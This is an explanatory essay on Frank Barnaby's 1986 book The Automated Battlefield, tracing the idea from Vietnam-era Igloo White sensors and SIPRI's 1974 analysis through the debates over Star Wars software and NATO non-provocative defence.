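# Frank Barnaby's The Automated Battlefield (1986) and computerized warfare

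## Who was Frank Barnaby, and where did the idea of an automated battlefield come from?

In 1986 the British nuclear physicist Frank Barnaby published *The Automated Battlefield*, a 180-page book about a battlefield on which machines find targets, decide on the response, fire and check the result, with people involved in few or none of these steps. Barnaby thought that machines might fight whole wars within two or three decades. American scientists and officers had already developed the idea of an automated battlefield during the Vietnam War, and in 1974 the research institute that Barnaby directed published a long assessment of it under the same title.

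Barnaby (1927–2020) worked at the Atomic Weapons Research Establishment at Aldermaston from 1951 to 1957, then lectured at University College London until 1967. In the late 1960s he was executive secretary of the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to discuss arms control. From 1971 to 1981 he directed the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose obituary of him gives these dates. He supervised its yearbook, an annual survey of the world's arms races and the attempts to stop them. He believed that knowledge about armaments should be easy for anyone to get, and he kept writing about weapons after he left SIPRI. In 1985, the year before the book came out, he took up a chair of international relations at the University of Minnesota.

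### A barrier across the trail

The automated battlefield began as a substitute for bombing. In March 1965 the United States opened a sustained air campaign against North Vietnam, and within a year Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in it. Troops and supplies kept moving south along the Ho Chi Minh trail, a network of jungle roads and footpaths in southern Laos. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a law professor at Harvard, suggested building a barrier instead. *Igloo White* (Correll, 2004) describes the proposal as 160 miles of minefields, barbed wire, ditches and strong points across Vietnam and Laos.

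McNamara put the idea to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short studies for the Pentagon, and their version relied much more on electronics. Nalty (2005) describes it in *The War against Trucks*, the US Air Force's own history of the campaign. Aircraft would scatter aspirin-sized mines along the trail, which would be harmless but make a noise when a boot or a tyre set them off. Microphones adapted from submarine hunting would pick up the noise and broadcast it to an aircraft overhead, which would relay it to a control centre. There, a chart of every microphone would show where to send the bombers. The Jasons estimated the cost at about $800 million, excluding the aircraft. They also warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to trick the sensors, sweep the mines and build roads where there were no sensors. All of these except perhaps the sweeping turned out to matter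 a great deal.

Senior officers disliked the plan. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, called it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical". According to Correll, he also objected that no fence is foolproof without men to cover it by fire. McNamara went ahead anyway. The manned part of the barrier, along the border between the two Vietnams, achieved little. In January 1968 the military took its sensors to defend the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh, and the Pentagon announced its cancellation in March 1969. The part over Laos, code-named Igloo White, ran from late 1967 until 1972.

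### Westmoreland's ten years

By October 1969 Westmoreland was Chief of Staff of the US Army, and he had been more impressed by sensors than by the fence. On 14 October he told the annual luncheon of the Association of the United States Army that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield." A newsletter reprinted the speech the next month as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future* (1969).

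Westmoreland's argument starts from a complaint about Vietnam. The army had arrived with plenty of firepower and helicopters but could not find the enemy, and it ended up using its infantry largely for searching. Sensors, radar and computers could now take over much of the search. A commander who always knew where enemy forces were, and could fire on them at once, would no longer need large forces to hold them in place while the guns got ready. Westmoreland was confident that Americans would applaud inventions that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine."

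In the speech, Westmoreland predicted a smaller infantry, but he said the army would still need mobile combat forces and skilled soldiers. He did not propose that computers should choose whom to kill. Gordon (2022), in *Automated Warfare Is Nothing New*, interprets his phrase about needing fewer troops to "fix the opposition" as a euphemism for killing, but in the speech, to fix an enemy means to pin him down.

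### Four phases of a battle

How close was any of this to existing? The SIPRI Yearbook for 1974 gave the question a chapter of its own. John Stares and Carl Erik Tottie wrote it, and Barnaby directed the yearbook. SIPRI's *The automated battlefield* begins by cutting a battle into four phases:

1. Intelligence gathering: finding and identifying the enemy.
2. Decision-making: choosing what to do about him.
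3. Action: firing the weapons.
4. Impact monitoring: checking the result, to see whether the sequence has to start again.

In an ordinary battle people carry out all four phases, mostly with their own eyes. The battlefield is partly automated if machines take over one phase, and fully automated if they take over all four, with sensors sending data to computers that choose the response and control the weapons. The machines would largely be replacing what soldiers call command and control, the people, computers and communications through which commanders learn what is happening and give orders.

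Machines had long done single jobs in war. A land mine goes off without any further decision by the soldier who laid it, and radar had been aiming anti-aircraft guns for decades. The attempt to join the phases was new. The chapter describes three American systems in Vietnam that tried this to different degrees. In the simplest, an infantry unit planted sensors along the paths near its position, and an officer who knew the ground and the whereabouts of civilians decided what to do when one went off. The second, McNamara's barrier, also relied on troops. The third, Igloo White, had no ground troops, and every part of it could in theory have run by itself, so SIPRI treats it as the only system that fully matched the concept.

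### Igloo White from sensor to bomb

Aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors along the trail to detect people and vehicles. About 80 percent still worked after the fall, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Some hung in the trees by their parachutes and picked up sound. Others buried themselves in the ground and detected vibration, leaving only an antenna made to look like a plant. Most sensors of both kinds could detect a person at about 30 metres and a vehicle at about 300, though one acoustic model could detect vehicles up to 1,600 metres away. Magnetic sensors could detect a man with a rifle only within three or four metres. The small sensors' radios had a range of a kilometre at most along the ground, so aircraft circled overhead day and night to relay the signals.

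The signals went to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, which originally had two IBM 360-65 computers, then about the most powerful on the market. This phase matters most because it is where a machine might decide to attack. Gordon writes that on this battlefield "the computers decided where and when to drop the bombs", and she therefore calls Igloo White a forerunner of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. But in SIPRI's account, which draws on Senate hearings of 1970, an assessment officer watched the sensors in his area light up. When he recognised the pattern of a convoy, he called up a sketch of the road on his screen, and the computer moved the target along it. The chapter adds that a computer could do the officer's job by sending the target's coordinates straight to an aircraft or a missile, but that human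 operators were still the usual arrangement. Gordon's claim therefore goes too far, though she does have a point about distance, because the officer never saw a truck, only a pattern of signals that trucks usually make.

The centre often used F-4 Phantom jets for the attack. A ground station sent the target's grid coordinates, and a computer on board steered the aircraft there and released the bombs. But the radio navigation of the period could place an aircraft only to within about half a nautical mile by day, and at night the error might grow to more than five. A guided weapon (a missile, bomb or shell that corrects its course towards its target after launch) is of little use to a crew that does not know where the target is. Crews dropped laser-guided bombs on the trail only where somebody could see the truck and hold a beam on it.

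Otherwise they bombed the whole area. The CBU-24, one of the most common cluster bombs, spread 600 bomblets over a strip about a kilometre long and 300 metres wide. Each bomblet threw out some 300 steel pellets, for a total of about 180,000 per bomb. William Evans, an Air Force general, explained to reporters in 1971 that the sensors detected sound, not images, so they could locate a target only to within a zone, and the bombs had to fill that zone.

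This technical problem is also a legal and moral one. Under the law of war's rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and may aim only at combatants. A bomb that covers 30 hectares cannot do that by itself, so the distinction depended on the sensors, which provided very little information. A seismic sensor could mistake an animal for a man, and SIPRI points out that a magnetic one could not tell a soldier's rifle from a farmer's spade.

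It is not even clear that the night attacks hit many trucks. Nalty quotes General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the US Seventh Air Force, as saying nobody could prove that jets bombing convoys at night from sensor plots had "killed a single truck". The most effective aircraft against trucks on the trail was the AC-130 gunship, a converted transport aircraft. It relied less on automation, as its crew found most of their targets themselves with night-vision equipment.

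The remaining phase, checking the results, was arguably the weakest. The same sensors were supposed to report whether the target had gone, but if they went silent after a raid, the bombs might have destroyed either the trucks or the sensors. (Sensors were surprisingly tough, and one kept working after gunners had fired about 400 artillery rounds at the ground around it.) The Air Force also sent reconnaissance jets at dawn to photograph the wrecks. In the first six weeks of one such effort, in the dry season of 1969–70, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The North Vietnamese may have dragged wrecks away, and crews may have reported the wrong coordinates, so the true share was probably higher, though nobody could say by how much.

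The claims rose every year, from 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69 to 20,000 two years later. The last figure exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam, and the intelligence agencies began cutting the pilots' claims by 75 percent. Correll is kinder to the Air Force and cites a historian who found that the claims roughly match North Vietnam's truck imports. Nalty has a better explanation for the 1971 surge in imports, which is that Hanoi was preparing for a big offensive and expected to lose trucks in it.

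### Buffaloes, bulldozers and 600 tanks

The North Vietnamese adapted quickly. A Pentagon official said in 1968 that American troops usually captured a document explaining how to beat a new device within a few months of its arrival. A bag of urine in a tree could fool the chemical sensor that the Americans called the "people sniffer". According to one report that SIPRI repeats, sensors registered a herd of water buffaloes as tanks because the animals were carrying containers of petrol that made a similar sloshing sound. The centre in Thailand also received more information than it could handle, and a program that filters out signals classed as unimportant may well discard signs of a surprise attack.

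The most embarrassing failure came in 1972, when some 600 North Vietnamese tanks reportedly turned up in South Vietnam without having set off an alarm. The yearbook chapter tentatively suggests that bulldozers working along the trail had masked the tanks from the sensors. That May, the Air Force's analysts told their commander that the sensors had worked but covered only the roads the Americans knew about, and that much of the build-up had come by other roads. The analysts' explanation seems more likely, since by Nalty's account every dry season revealed stretches of the network that nobody had suspected. It is also more worrying for anyone who wants to automate a battle, because better sensors would not have helped unless somebody knew where to put them.

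Estimates of the electronic battlefield's cost vary widely. Nalty counts $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment, $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and about $200 million a year for operation. Gordon gives a billion dollars a year for five years. The estimates differ partly because they include different things. In March 1971, a member of Congress put the cost at $3.25 billion. The GAO noted in a letter to that member that its own figures covered only the sensor systems and their associated munitions. Nalty's estimate is itemised and safer to use. He concludes that the system raised the cost of the war for North Vietnam and inconvenienced the country but did not stop it.

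### What SIPRI expected in 1974

The yearbook's own judgement was "only mixed success", though it noted that the Americans had rushed most of the equipment into use before testing it properly. According to the chapter, a fully automated battlefield would probably be feasible only in certain restricted areas, and one on the scale Westmoreland described in his speech was not to be expected in the foreseeable future. Armies would instead add selected techniques to their existing forces.

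The main reason was jamming. Igloo White relied on radio throughout, and North Vietnam had hardly any means of interfering with it. Two industrial states at war would have the means, and the radio bands in Europe were already crowded. SIPRI thought that jamming might make a whole automated system useless. Also, neither side could count on controlling the air, as the Americans had over Laos, and without that control it would be hard to drop sensors behind enemy lines or to keep relay aircraft circling above them.

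These difficulties affect an attacker more than a defender. A defender can plant sensors in front of his own positions, pick up their signals nearby and protect the relay aircraft with his own guns. An attack moves too fast and too unpredictably for anyone to program a computer for it in advance, so people would still have to make the decisions. The idea that the new technology favours the defender was therefore already in the yearbook of Barnaby's institute twelve years before he recommended that NATO arm itself for defence only. However, the chapter singled out one defensive use, border systems that fire automatically, as extremely dangerous in peacetime, because a computer's mistake could land a warhead on a neighbour's territory.

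Some opponents of the war expected far more from the technology, and feared it for that reason. Science for the People's *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)* (1973), an essay in a magazine of radical scientists, predicted that within a few years the United States would fight with remotely piloted vehicles, as drones steered by a distant operator were then called. A hundred operators, aided by computers, would fly 500 aircraft. Such a war would cost perhaps a hundredth as much as the air war in Indochina, too little for Congress to control it through the budget, and with no American dead, there would be no grieving families to protest. The essay does not show how it arrived at these numbers, its timetable was much too short, and it dismissed jamming as "a partial solution at best". Its political argument is that a government able to fight without risking its own people loses one of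 the ordinary restraints on going to war. That argument does not depend on the essay's technical predictions, and it could apply to a much less perfect system.

SIPRI worried more about the people being targeted. Public debate had centred on the fear that automated systems would kill indiscriminately, and SIPRI's chapter takes neither side. It says automation may even make it easier to tell friend from foe when machines and human senses work closely together, since a live signal on a screen can be a better guide than a scout's report that arrives hours late. It quotes a later statement by Westmoreland that the army would always need the tactical decisions "that only human judgement can provide". But SIPRI expected automation to make telling friend from foe harder where machines replaced human senses altogether, and it doubted that engineering would soon solve this. An army might give its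 own troops transmitters that identify them as friends, though probably not all of them, and it certainly could not give one to every civilian in a war zone. The chapter recommends only avoiding uses that are likely to promote indiscriminate killing. It does not call for a ban, or for what people now call human control, the requirement that a person make, or be able to stop, the decision to use force.

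## What does the book say would happen when machines take over the fighting?

Sidgwick & Jackson published *The Automated Battlefield* in London in 1986. The Free Press published an American edition that October, and the book catalogue OBNB lists a 1987 paperback from Oxford University Press. The account of the argument below draws on a *Publishers Weekly* notice of 29 September 1986, summaries by publishers and booksellers, and a long, anonymous Goodreads review from March 2025. That review is the only source for Barnaby's views on tanks, warships and recruitment.

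Barnaby believed that within 20 or 30 years, by about 2006 to 2016, machines and computerized missiles could fight a war with no direct human intervention. He had been working on the subject for some years, and had written a chapter called "Microelectronics in war" for a 1982 report to the Club of Rome. The press had also covered the subject. A *Bibliography* on Stanford University's computer science site includes "Birth of the Killer Robots" (*Newsweek*, June 1984) and "Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility" (the computer magazine *Byte*, January 1985).

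### From the sensor to the warhead

The publisher's summary bases this forecast on four developments: better surveillance and target-finding, more intelligent missiles, more destructive conventional warheads, and the automation of command, control and communications. These cover most of the four phases into which SIPRI had divided a battle in 1974. The only phase without its own technology on the list is checking results, which Igloo White had done very badly.

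The summary mentions satellites, unmanned aircraft and underground sensors for surveillance. One kind of sensor can make up for what another misses. A satellite covers a wide area but may pass over it only now and then. A buried sensor works continuously but provides no images, so an unmanned aircraft can inspect whatever set it off.

Missiles had already improved a great deal. In 1972 four aircraft with laser-guided bombs knocked out the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 871 earlier sorties had done only superficial damage to it, and eleven aircraft had been lost. In 1966 the US Air Force had required that half of such bombs land within 25 feet of the target and that the guidance work at least 80 percent of the time. RAND judged from aerial photographs that the bombs had met or exceeded the accuracy requirement.

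But somebody still had to hold the laser beam on the bridge, and Egyptian soldiers had to steer the wire-guided missiles that destroyed many Israeli tanks in 1973. An "intelligent" missile would carry its own sensor and computer and find the target by itself, so it would not need a person near the target, or perhaps anywhere.

More destructive conventional warheads mattered to automated warfare because NATO planned to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield if a Soviet tank attack broke through, and some strategists now thought that conventional weapons could do the same job. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the British Atlantic Committee as calling for the removal of battlefield nuclear weapons, "whose role could now be fulfilled by conventional weapons". If that was right, an automated army could fight the main battle instead of only supporting the nuclear forces.

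Command and control would link all this together. In *Don't Count on NORAD's Computers*, Horwood (1985) describes the American version as a worldwide net of satellites, radio links and software that connects the weapons to each other, and finds it better in theory than in practice. If command and control were automated, computers would combine the reports from many sensors into one picture, decide which targets matter most and assign a weapon to each. In *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article on military electronics, an officer lists the components as processing, computers, displays, the "fusing of data" and artificial intelligence.

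Barnaby had good reason to expect the four to combine, since each is much more useful with the others. Igloo White could send a jet to a map reference, but the jet's bombs could not search for the truck. A missile that can search for it still has to be sent to roughly the right place. Once there are thousands of sensors and thousands of missiles, a human staff becomes the slowest part of the system, which creates a strong temptation to automate the staff's work as well.

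It is not entirely clear how much of the fighting Barnaby thought machines would take over. *Publishers Weekly* says he forecast war without direct human intervention, while the publisher's summary describes mechanized drones advancing as commanders watch on video screens and decide on strategy. Both could be true if people choose the aims of the battle and machines carry them out. But neither description settles whether he thought commanders would be able to stop an attack or only watch it, which are very different roles.

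The timetable was much bolder than anything in SIPRI's 1974 yearbook. *Moths to the Flame*, a 1990s book about computers, was also more cautious, estimating that it would take another thirty to fifty years for machines to become capable and cheap enough to replace many soldiers.

### Too lethal for people, and too few of them

Technology makes an automated battlefield possible, and Barnaby's main reason for armies to want one was that weapons had become too deadly. According to the description of the paperback at Menrva Books, the military was growing more interested in robots because such deadly weapons had left people less able "either physically or psychologically" to face a battle.

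The psychological half of this claim has some support. According to Macmillan's *No More Heroes*, a book about madness and war, more American soldiers became psychiatric casualties than were killed by enemy fire in every war since the First World War. This shows that battle has long been more than many people can bear, but not that the problem was getting worse, as Barnaby's argument seems to require. Armies also kept relying on human soldiers through all of those wars.

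Barnaby also expected that armies would have fewer young people to recruit and would make up the numbers with automation and autonomous weapons. The reader on Goodreads found this part of the book very interesting but did not accept the conclusion. He thought armies would always need large numbers of people, because only people can fight on any terrain with whatever is available. This is a good objection to the idea of a war with no soldiers, but a much weaker one to the idea of an army replacing half of its soldiers, which would still be an enormous change.

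### Are tanks and warships obsolete?

Barnaby seems to have thought it made little sense to go on building expensive tanks if a cheap missile could find and destroy them, and he thought the same of surface warships. One reader complains that the book constantly calls various weapons obsolete, and answers that people have buried and revived the tank "more times than Dracula".

The argument behind the joke is that tanks were never invulnerable. Even in the Second World War, guns firing from ambush destroyed plenty of the much-admired German ones. Armies kept tanks because infantry needs heavy, accurate fire close at hand from something that can survive being shot at. A light, fast vehicle cannot replace them, because mines and artillery will stop it just as quickly. Similarly, warships travel in groups and shoot back, so an attacker has to fire enough missiles at once to overwhelm them. The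 reader also points out an apparent inconsistency in Barnaby's view: he wanted tanks to be lighter, smaller and faster, yet rated Western tanks, which were none of these things, well above the others.

The objection shows that a tank can be vulnerable without being obsolete. A weapon is obsolete when something else does its job better, and a missile that destroys tanks cannot take and hold a town. But Barnaby's forecast does not depend on tanks becoming obsolete. It is enough that so many crews die that armies look for ways to take them out of the vehicle, since a tank without a crew would still fit his automated battlefield.

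### Killing without regret

*Publishers Weekly* reports that the book raises two moral questions. The first is whether machines can distinguish combatants from noncombatants. The second is whether the world will enter an age of "new barbarism" if people allow machines "to kill humans with nonchalance and without regret".

Better sensors than Igloo White's would help distinguish civilians from combatants, but they would not remove the difficulty, because civilians have no shape or temperature that sets them apart. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender. To tell which, one has to understand what he is doing and why.

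Complete automation would not necessarily remove the problem, because wars reach towns and one side may automate long before the other. If both sides sent only machines, a weapon would have the much easier task of telling machines from people and sparing all the people. But Barnaby refers to machines that kill humans, so he evidently did not expect them to fight only each other.

The worry about barbarism does not depend on machines making mistakes. A machine that hit only enemy soldiers would still kill them without regret, since it cannot feel any. This could matter because regret, or the expectation of it, restrains people before they kill. A soldier may hold fire because he does not want to live with what he is about to do, and an army of machines would lack that restraint. The word "barbarism" describes people, so the worry may also be about the society that sends the machines. A country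 that has arranged its wars so that none of its citizens has to kill anyone in person may find killing easier to order.

But soldiers also kill out of fear, hatred and revenge, and machines don't feel these either. Whether removing human feeling from battle makes it crueller depends on which feelings influence soldiers' behaviour more. The argument about society is harder to answer this way, because it would hold even if the machines behaved better than soldiers do. Science for the People had made a similar point in 1973 about governments that can fight without risking their own citizens, though Barnaby's phrase emphasises the people killed.

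Automation would spare only the soldiers of the side that owns the machines, which is in some tension with the case for it. The reader took Barnaby's talk of an end to human troops to be humanitarian, and sparing soldiers from an unbearable battlefield is certainly a humane aim.

### Would the software work?

While Barnaby was writing, the Pentagon was funding research into much of what he described. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Program, with $600 million to develop artificial intelligence for military use. *Computing, research, and war*, an article in a journal for computer scientists, lists the program's three applications: a self-driving land vehicle, a computerized "associate" for pilots, and a battle management system. Each was linked to one of the armed services.

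The plan is weaker evidence for Barnaby's forecast than it seems, because its applications were partly a sales pitch. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn of DARPA had envisioned a programme that nobody thought Washington would fund. Robert Cooper, who ran the agency, helped build the pitch around three weapons-related systems so that politicians could see what they were paying for. Cooper also wanted the applications to steer the research, but the plan is still better evidence of what Congress would fund than of what engineers expected to deliver.

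Some computer scientists were alarmed. In June 1985, Jonathan Jacky attacked the software plans for "Star Wars", the missile defence President Reagan had proposed in 1983, in an article for *The Atlantic*. He thinks it was the first in a popular publication to do so. He then wrote a chapter on Strategic Computing for *Computers in Battle* (1987). In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later collection of these pieces, he recalls the "wide-eyed claims and predictions" people were making for artificial intelligence at the time.

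The most detailed criticism came from David Parnas, who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and sat on the panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for Star Wars. He resigned from the panel in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. Parnas (1985) begins *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software is less reliable than a bridge. In most traditional engineering, a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, so an engineer can test a few cases and trust the mathematics for those in between. But a program has an enormous number of distinct states, and a single untested state may produce a completely different result.

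Star Wars would make this worse. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either looked like. It would run on a network of computers, parts of which the enemy might have destroyed or jammed. No one could test it under realistic conditions before the day of the attack, and the war would be over too soon for people to intervene or correct a fault. Parnas pointed out that armies normally correct their software in the field, and that debugging notes could be found on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He concluded that nobody could ever trust the system.

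Lin (1985) also warned, in the *Scientific American* article *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, that reliable software for missile defense might be impossible. According to Peace Magazine's *Star Wars*, James Fletcher, who had led the original Star Wars study, estimated that an adequate test would take fifty million debugging runs.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained in a letter of July 1985 that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against Star Wars. In his draft *Computing for SDI*, he also wrote that no law of computer science makes even the most complex programs impossible to verify. Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel when Parnas left, also argued that the software was feasible, in a public debate that Bowyer (2002) turned into teaching material on ethics. McCarthy was right that no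 such law exists, but verifying a program means proving that it does what its specification requires, and Parnas objected partly that nobody could write the specification without knowing what the enemy would do.

Parnas's argument does little to weaken the idea of intelligent missiles in Barnaby's forecast. It counts more against fully automated command, which, like Star Wars, would need very large programs to cope with an enemy who is trying to confuse them. Star Wars was among the technologies Barnaby described, and the tasks Parnas lists for it, from warning of an attack to evaluating each attempt to destroy a target, amount to an automated battlefield in space. Conditions on the ground are easier. An army can test an anti-tank missile on a range, use it in a small war and fix what goes wrong. It can also tolerate missing a tank far more easily than a missile defence can tolerate missing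 a nuclear warhead, which could destroy a city. Parnas himself tied his conclusions to the peculiar features of Star Wars.

The critics also had a different worry from Barnaby's. Parnas wrote that he had never objected to defence work as such and that his essays avoided politics. He feared that the country would rely on a system that would fail, whereas Barnaby feared what would happen if the machines worked. The two concerns overlap on telling combatants from civilians, since a faulty program may well kill the wrong people. Better software would answer that part of Barnaby's objection, but not his question about barbarism, because a perfectly reliable machine would still kill without regret, and its reliability would give governments more reason to use it.

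## What did Barnaby propose instead, and how was the book received?

Barnaby wanted NATO to rebuild its forces so that they could repel an invasion but could not mount one. Most writers called this non-provocative defence, but according to *Publishers Weekly*, Barnaby called it "conventional non-provocative defensive deterrence". He had already developed the idea with the Dutch physicist Egbert Boeker in a 60-page pamphlet, *Defence without offence* (1982). Reviews describe the book's version only briefly, so the details below come from Barnaby's other writing and from people with much the same goal.

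### A short war

NATO's strategy, Flexible Response, dated from 1967. If the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact invaded, NATO would fight first with conventional forces, then with battlefield nuclear weapons, and then with longer-range ones. Planners had hoped that stronger conventional forces would make the second step unnecessary, or at least delay it. But according to the British Atlantic Committee's *Diminishing the Nuclear Threat* (1984), a report by former commanders and officials who firmly supported NATO, the conventional balance had got worse instead, and the strategy now meant using battlefield nuclear weapons early.

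*Non-Nuclear, Non-Provocative Defence for Europe* (Barnaby and Boeker, 1988) quotes General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, as telling the Dutch Parliament on 13 January 1983 that "we have built ourselves a short war". He said NATO did not have the men, ammunition or reserve stocks to replace its losses for long, so it would have to escalate "fairly quickly". The usual estimate was that without nuclear weapons NATO would lose within a few weeks.

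Barnaby and Boeker point out that NATO might have to use these weapons on West German territory, where they would kill large numbers of the civilians NATO was supposed to protect. They thought the harm would be so great "as to make this use incredible". An opponent who does not believe a threat is not deterred by it, and carrying out this one would wreck the country NATO was defending.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer disputed that NATO would lose so fast in his 1982 article "Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe". White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, argues that Mearsheimer was plainly wrong about what NATO could do, and quotes the British defence secretary, Francis Pym, who warned in 1980 that an attack at short notice and a short war would suit the Soviet Union much better. Rogers was campaigning for better conventional forces, so he had a reason to stress their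 weakness. His view still mattered more than Mearsheimer's, because in a war he would have been the one asking for permission to use nuclear weapons.

### What NATO would keep and what it would give up

Non-provocative defence rests on an older distinction between offensive and defensive arms, which Buzan (1987), in *Non-Provocative Defence*, traces to disarmament conferences held before nuclear weapons existed. Unlike supporters of disarmament, who treat weapons themselves as the problem, its supporters object only to weapons that make a neighbour fear attack. They also reject the usual logic of arms control, in which two sides are safe because their offensive forces paralyse each other.

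The idea came back in the early 1980s, when the United States was preparing to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Dean (1987), in *Alternative Defense*, describes a "steady stream" of proposals for reorganising NATO's defences, and Barnaby's was one of them. Horst Afheldt, a West German, had suggested in the 1970s that small units be spread evenly across the whole country. They would threaten nobody, and no single unit would be worth a nuclear strike.

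In a typical version, NATO would keep anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, mines, obstacles and short-range aircraft. It would give up, or cut heavily, what an army needs to invade, such as large tank formations, long-range bombers and river-crossing equipment. This fits well with Barnaby's belief that tanks and surface warships were obsolete, which made giving them up seem a small loss.

It is less clear what would happen to nuclear weapons. Barnaby and Boeker call their defence non-nuclear. Smoke (1988), in *For a NATO Defensive Deterrent*, describes a similar goal and says Barnaby's is consistent with it. Under Smoke's plan, NATO would fight with only conventional weapons as long as the enemy did, but would keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, purely to deter the enemy from using nuclear weapons.

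To show why switching to defensive weapons would make an opponent feel safer, the Context Institute asks Western readers to imagine the Soviet Union withdrawing many of its tanks and long-range aircraft from Eastern Europe and putting in ditches, walls and anti-tank weapons. The West would be enormously relieved and would lose nothing, since it did not plan to invade.

Anders Boserup, a Danish researcher, made the argument more exact in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1988. Stability, he argued, has little to do with the two sides being equal. Each side's defence has to be stronger than the other side's offence. If D stands for defensive strength and O for offensive strength, the condition for two states A and B is:

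D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A)

In a hypothetical case where both sides have an offensive strength of 10 and a defensive strength of 8, they are equal, but whichever attacks first wins, so each has a reason to attack first in a crisis. If both cut their offensive strength to 4, they are still equal and neither can gain by attacking. One side can also improve matters alone. If A reduces its offensive strength, O(A), B becomes safer, and A does not endanger itself as long as its defensive strength, D(A), stays high.

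### The opposite plan

In *Sword and Shield*, Rogers (1983) drew a very different lesson from NATO's weakness. He expected the Pact to attack in successive waves, with fresh formations able to reach the front about 36 hours after the offensive began and more following at similar intervals. NATO would hold the first wave and hit the later ones on their way by attacking railways, river crossings, airfields and headquarters far behind the front. NATO called this follow-on forces attack. Tegnelia, in *Emerging Technology for Conventional Deterrence*, explains that it overlapped with AirLand Battle, a doctrine the United States had adopted for use anywhere in the world.

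The plan needed much of the technology Barnaby was writing about. A radar called Pave Mover would fly over friendly territory, track vehicles deep in the enemy's rear and correct the course of missiles already in flight. New munitions would scatter large numbers of bomblets over wide areas. Rogers wanted to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, and to check the results continuously, so his plan covered all four of SIPRI's phases of a battle. People would still make the decisions, though Rogers expected them to need help picking out the important information.

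Rogers also refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first. He argued that the threat of nuclear attack forced the Pact to plan to attack in waves, because massed troops would be too good a target. Losing that threat is a drawback of Barnaby's proposal. Accurate conventional missiles would also make massed troops vulnerable, though probably less so.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington wanted to go further and answer an invasion with a conventional offensive deep into Eastern Europe. *Military Strategy In Transition Defense And Deterrence In The 1980s* (Dunn, 1984) examines his proposal.

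Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a review of the *Bulletin* issue, finds two faults in plans for deep strikes. An alliance that meant to attack would draw up much the same plans, so Moscow could not be sure that NATO's were defensive. The plans also work only if NATO strikes very early, so NATO might misread a signal and start the war itself. The British Atlantic Committee wanted NATO to be able to hit enemy airfields, but it admitted that if a mass of conventional missiles appeared on Soviet radar, Moscow could not know whether they were nuclear.

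### Can an army be purely defensive?

One objection is that hardly any weapon is purely defensive. In 1973, for example, Egypt's anti-tank missiles protected soldiers who had just crossed the Suez Canal in a surprise attack. Supporters of non-provocative defence mostly accepted this and classed whole armies, rather than individual weapons, as offensive or defensive. An army without tanks, bridges or long supply columns cannot invade a large country, however many missiles it has. Boeker compared the mobile units in such a defence to a spider, which is deadly only inside its web. They would depend on a fixed network of troops, sensors and supplies that they could not take across the border.

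Events gave this reply some support. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced large Soviet cuts, including cuts to tank forces, and he also decided to pull assault-landing and river-crossing troops back from the front line. Science for Peace thought the withdrawal was as significant as the cuts. Both sides evidently had a fair idea of which units made an invasion possible.

The objection that a purely defensive army might lose is harder to answer. The British Atlantic Committee wrote that relying on anti-tank missiles instead of tanks would commit NATO to "defeat by progressive attrition". The attacker chooses the time and place, and if he takes a town, the defender has to retake it. The war in Ukraine has strengthened this objection. CEPA's *The Tank Is Dead Oh No It Isn’t* accepts that mines and drones have made tanks much easier to find and destroy, but finds that tanks still play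 a crucial role. A purely defensive army may also be a weaker deterrent, because an attacker who knows that his own country won't be invaded in return risks only the forces he sends.

Supporters answered that defenders have advantages NATO was not fully using. They can prepare the ground, store ammunition where they will need it and train on the terrain where they will fight. They can also save the money an invading army spends on moving and supplying itself over long distances. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. However, the rule applies to single engagements, not whole wars, and does not hold if the attacker achieves surprise.

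Some designs also kept a limited number of tanks for local counter-attacks, which answers about half of the committee's objection. NATO could recover lost ground. To attack the airfields that enemy aircraft were using, however, it would need the kind of long-range weapons that the proposal was meant to remove.

Losing the means to invade matters less if NATO would never have crossed the border anyway. In *Manoeuvre Warfare in the Baltic*, Milevski similarly argues that static defence suits the Baltic states today better than a war of movement, partly because NATO's offensive manoeuvres would always stop at the Russian border.

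In June 1986, *Emerging Technologies and Military Doctrine* (Barnaby and ter Borg 1986) brought together papers from a workshop where two participants, Charles Dick and Lutz Unterseher, had disagreed about whether a West German design for non-provocative defence would work militarily. The editors asked them to reconstruct their exchange on paper and published it as a *Dialogue on the Military Effectiveness of Non-provocative Defence*. In introducing it, they admitted that so short a text could not do justice to either man's position.

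Stephen Flanagan of the Pentagon's National Defense University objected on political grounds. He conceded that a defensive posture might suit the Soviet leaders of 1988, but asked what would happen if their successors went back to the old ways. Science for Peace called this "grotesque", since on that reasoning the confrontation could never end, and added that the Soviet Union would need longer to rebuild an invasion force than NATO would need to respond. That is probably true of tank armies, which are hard to hide. But NATO's governments would have to act on the warning, and they might well spend the time arguing about what it meant.

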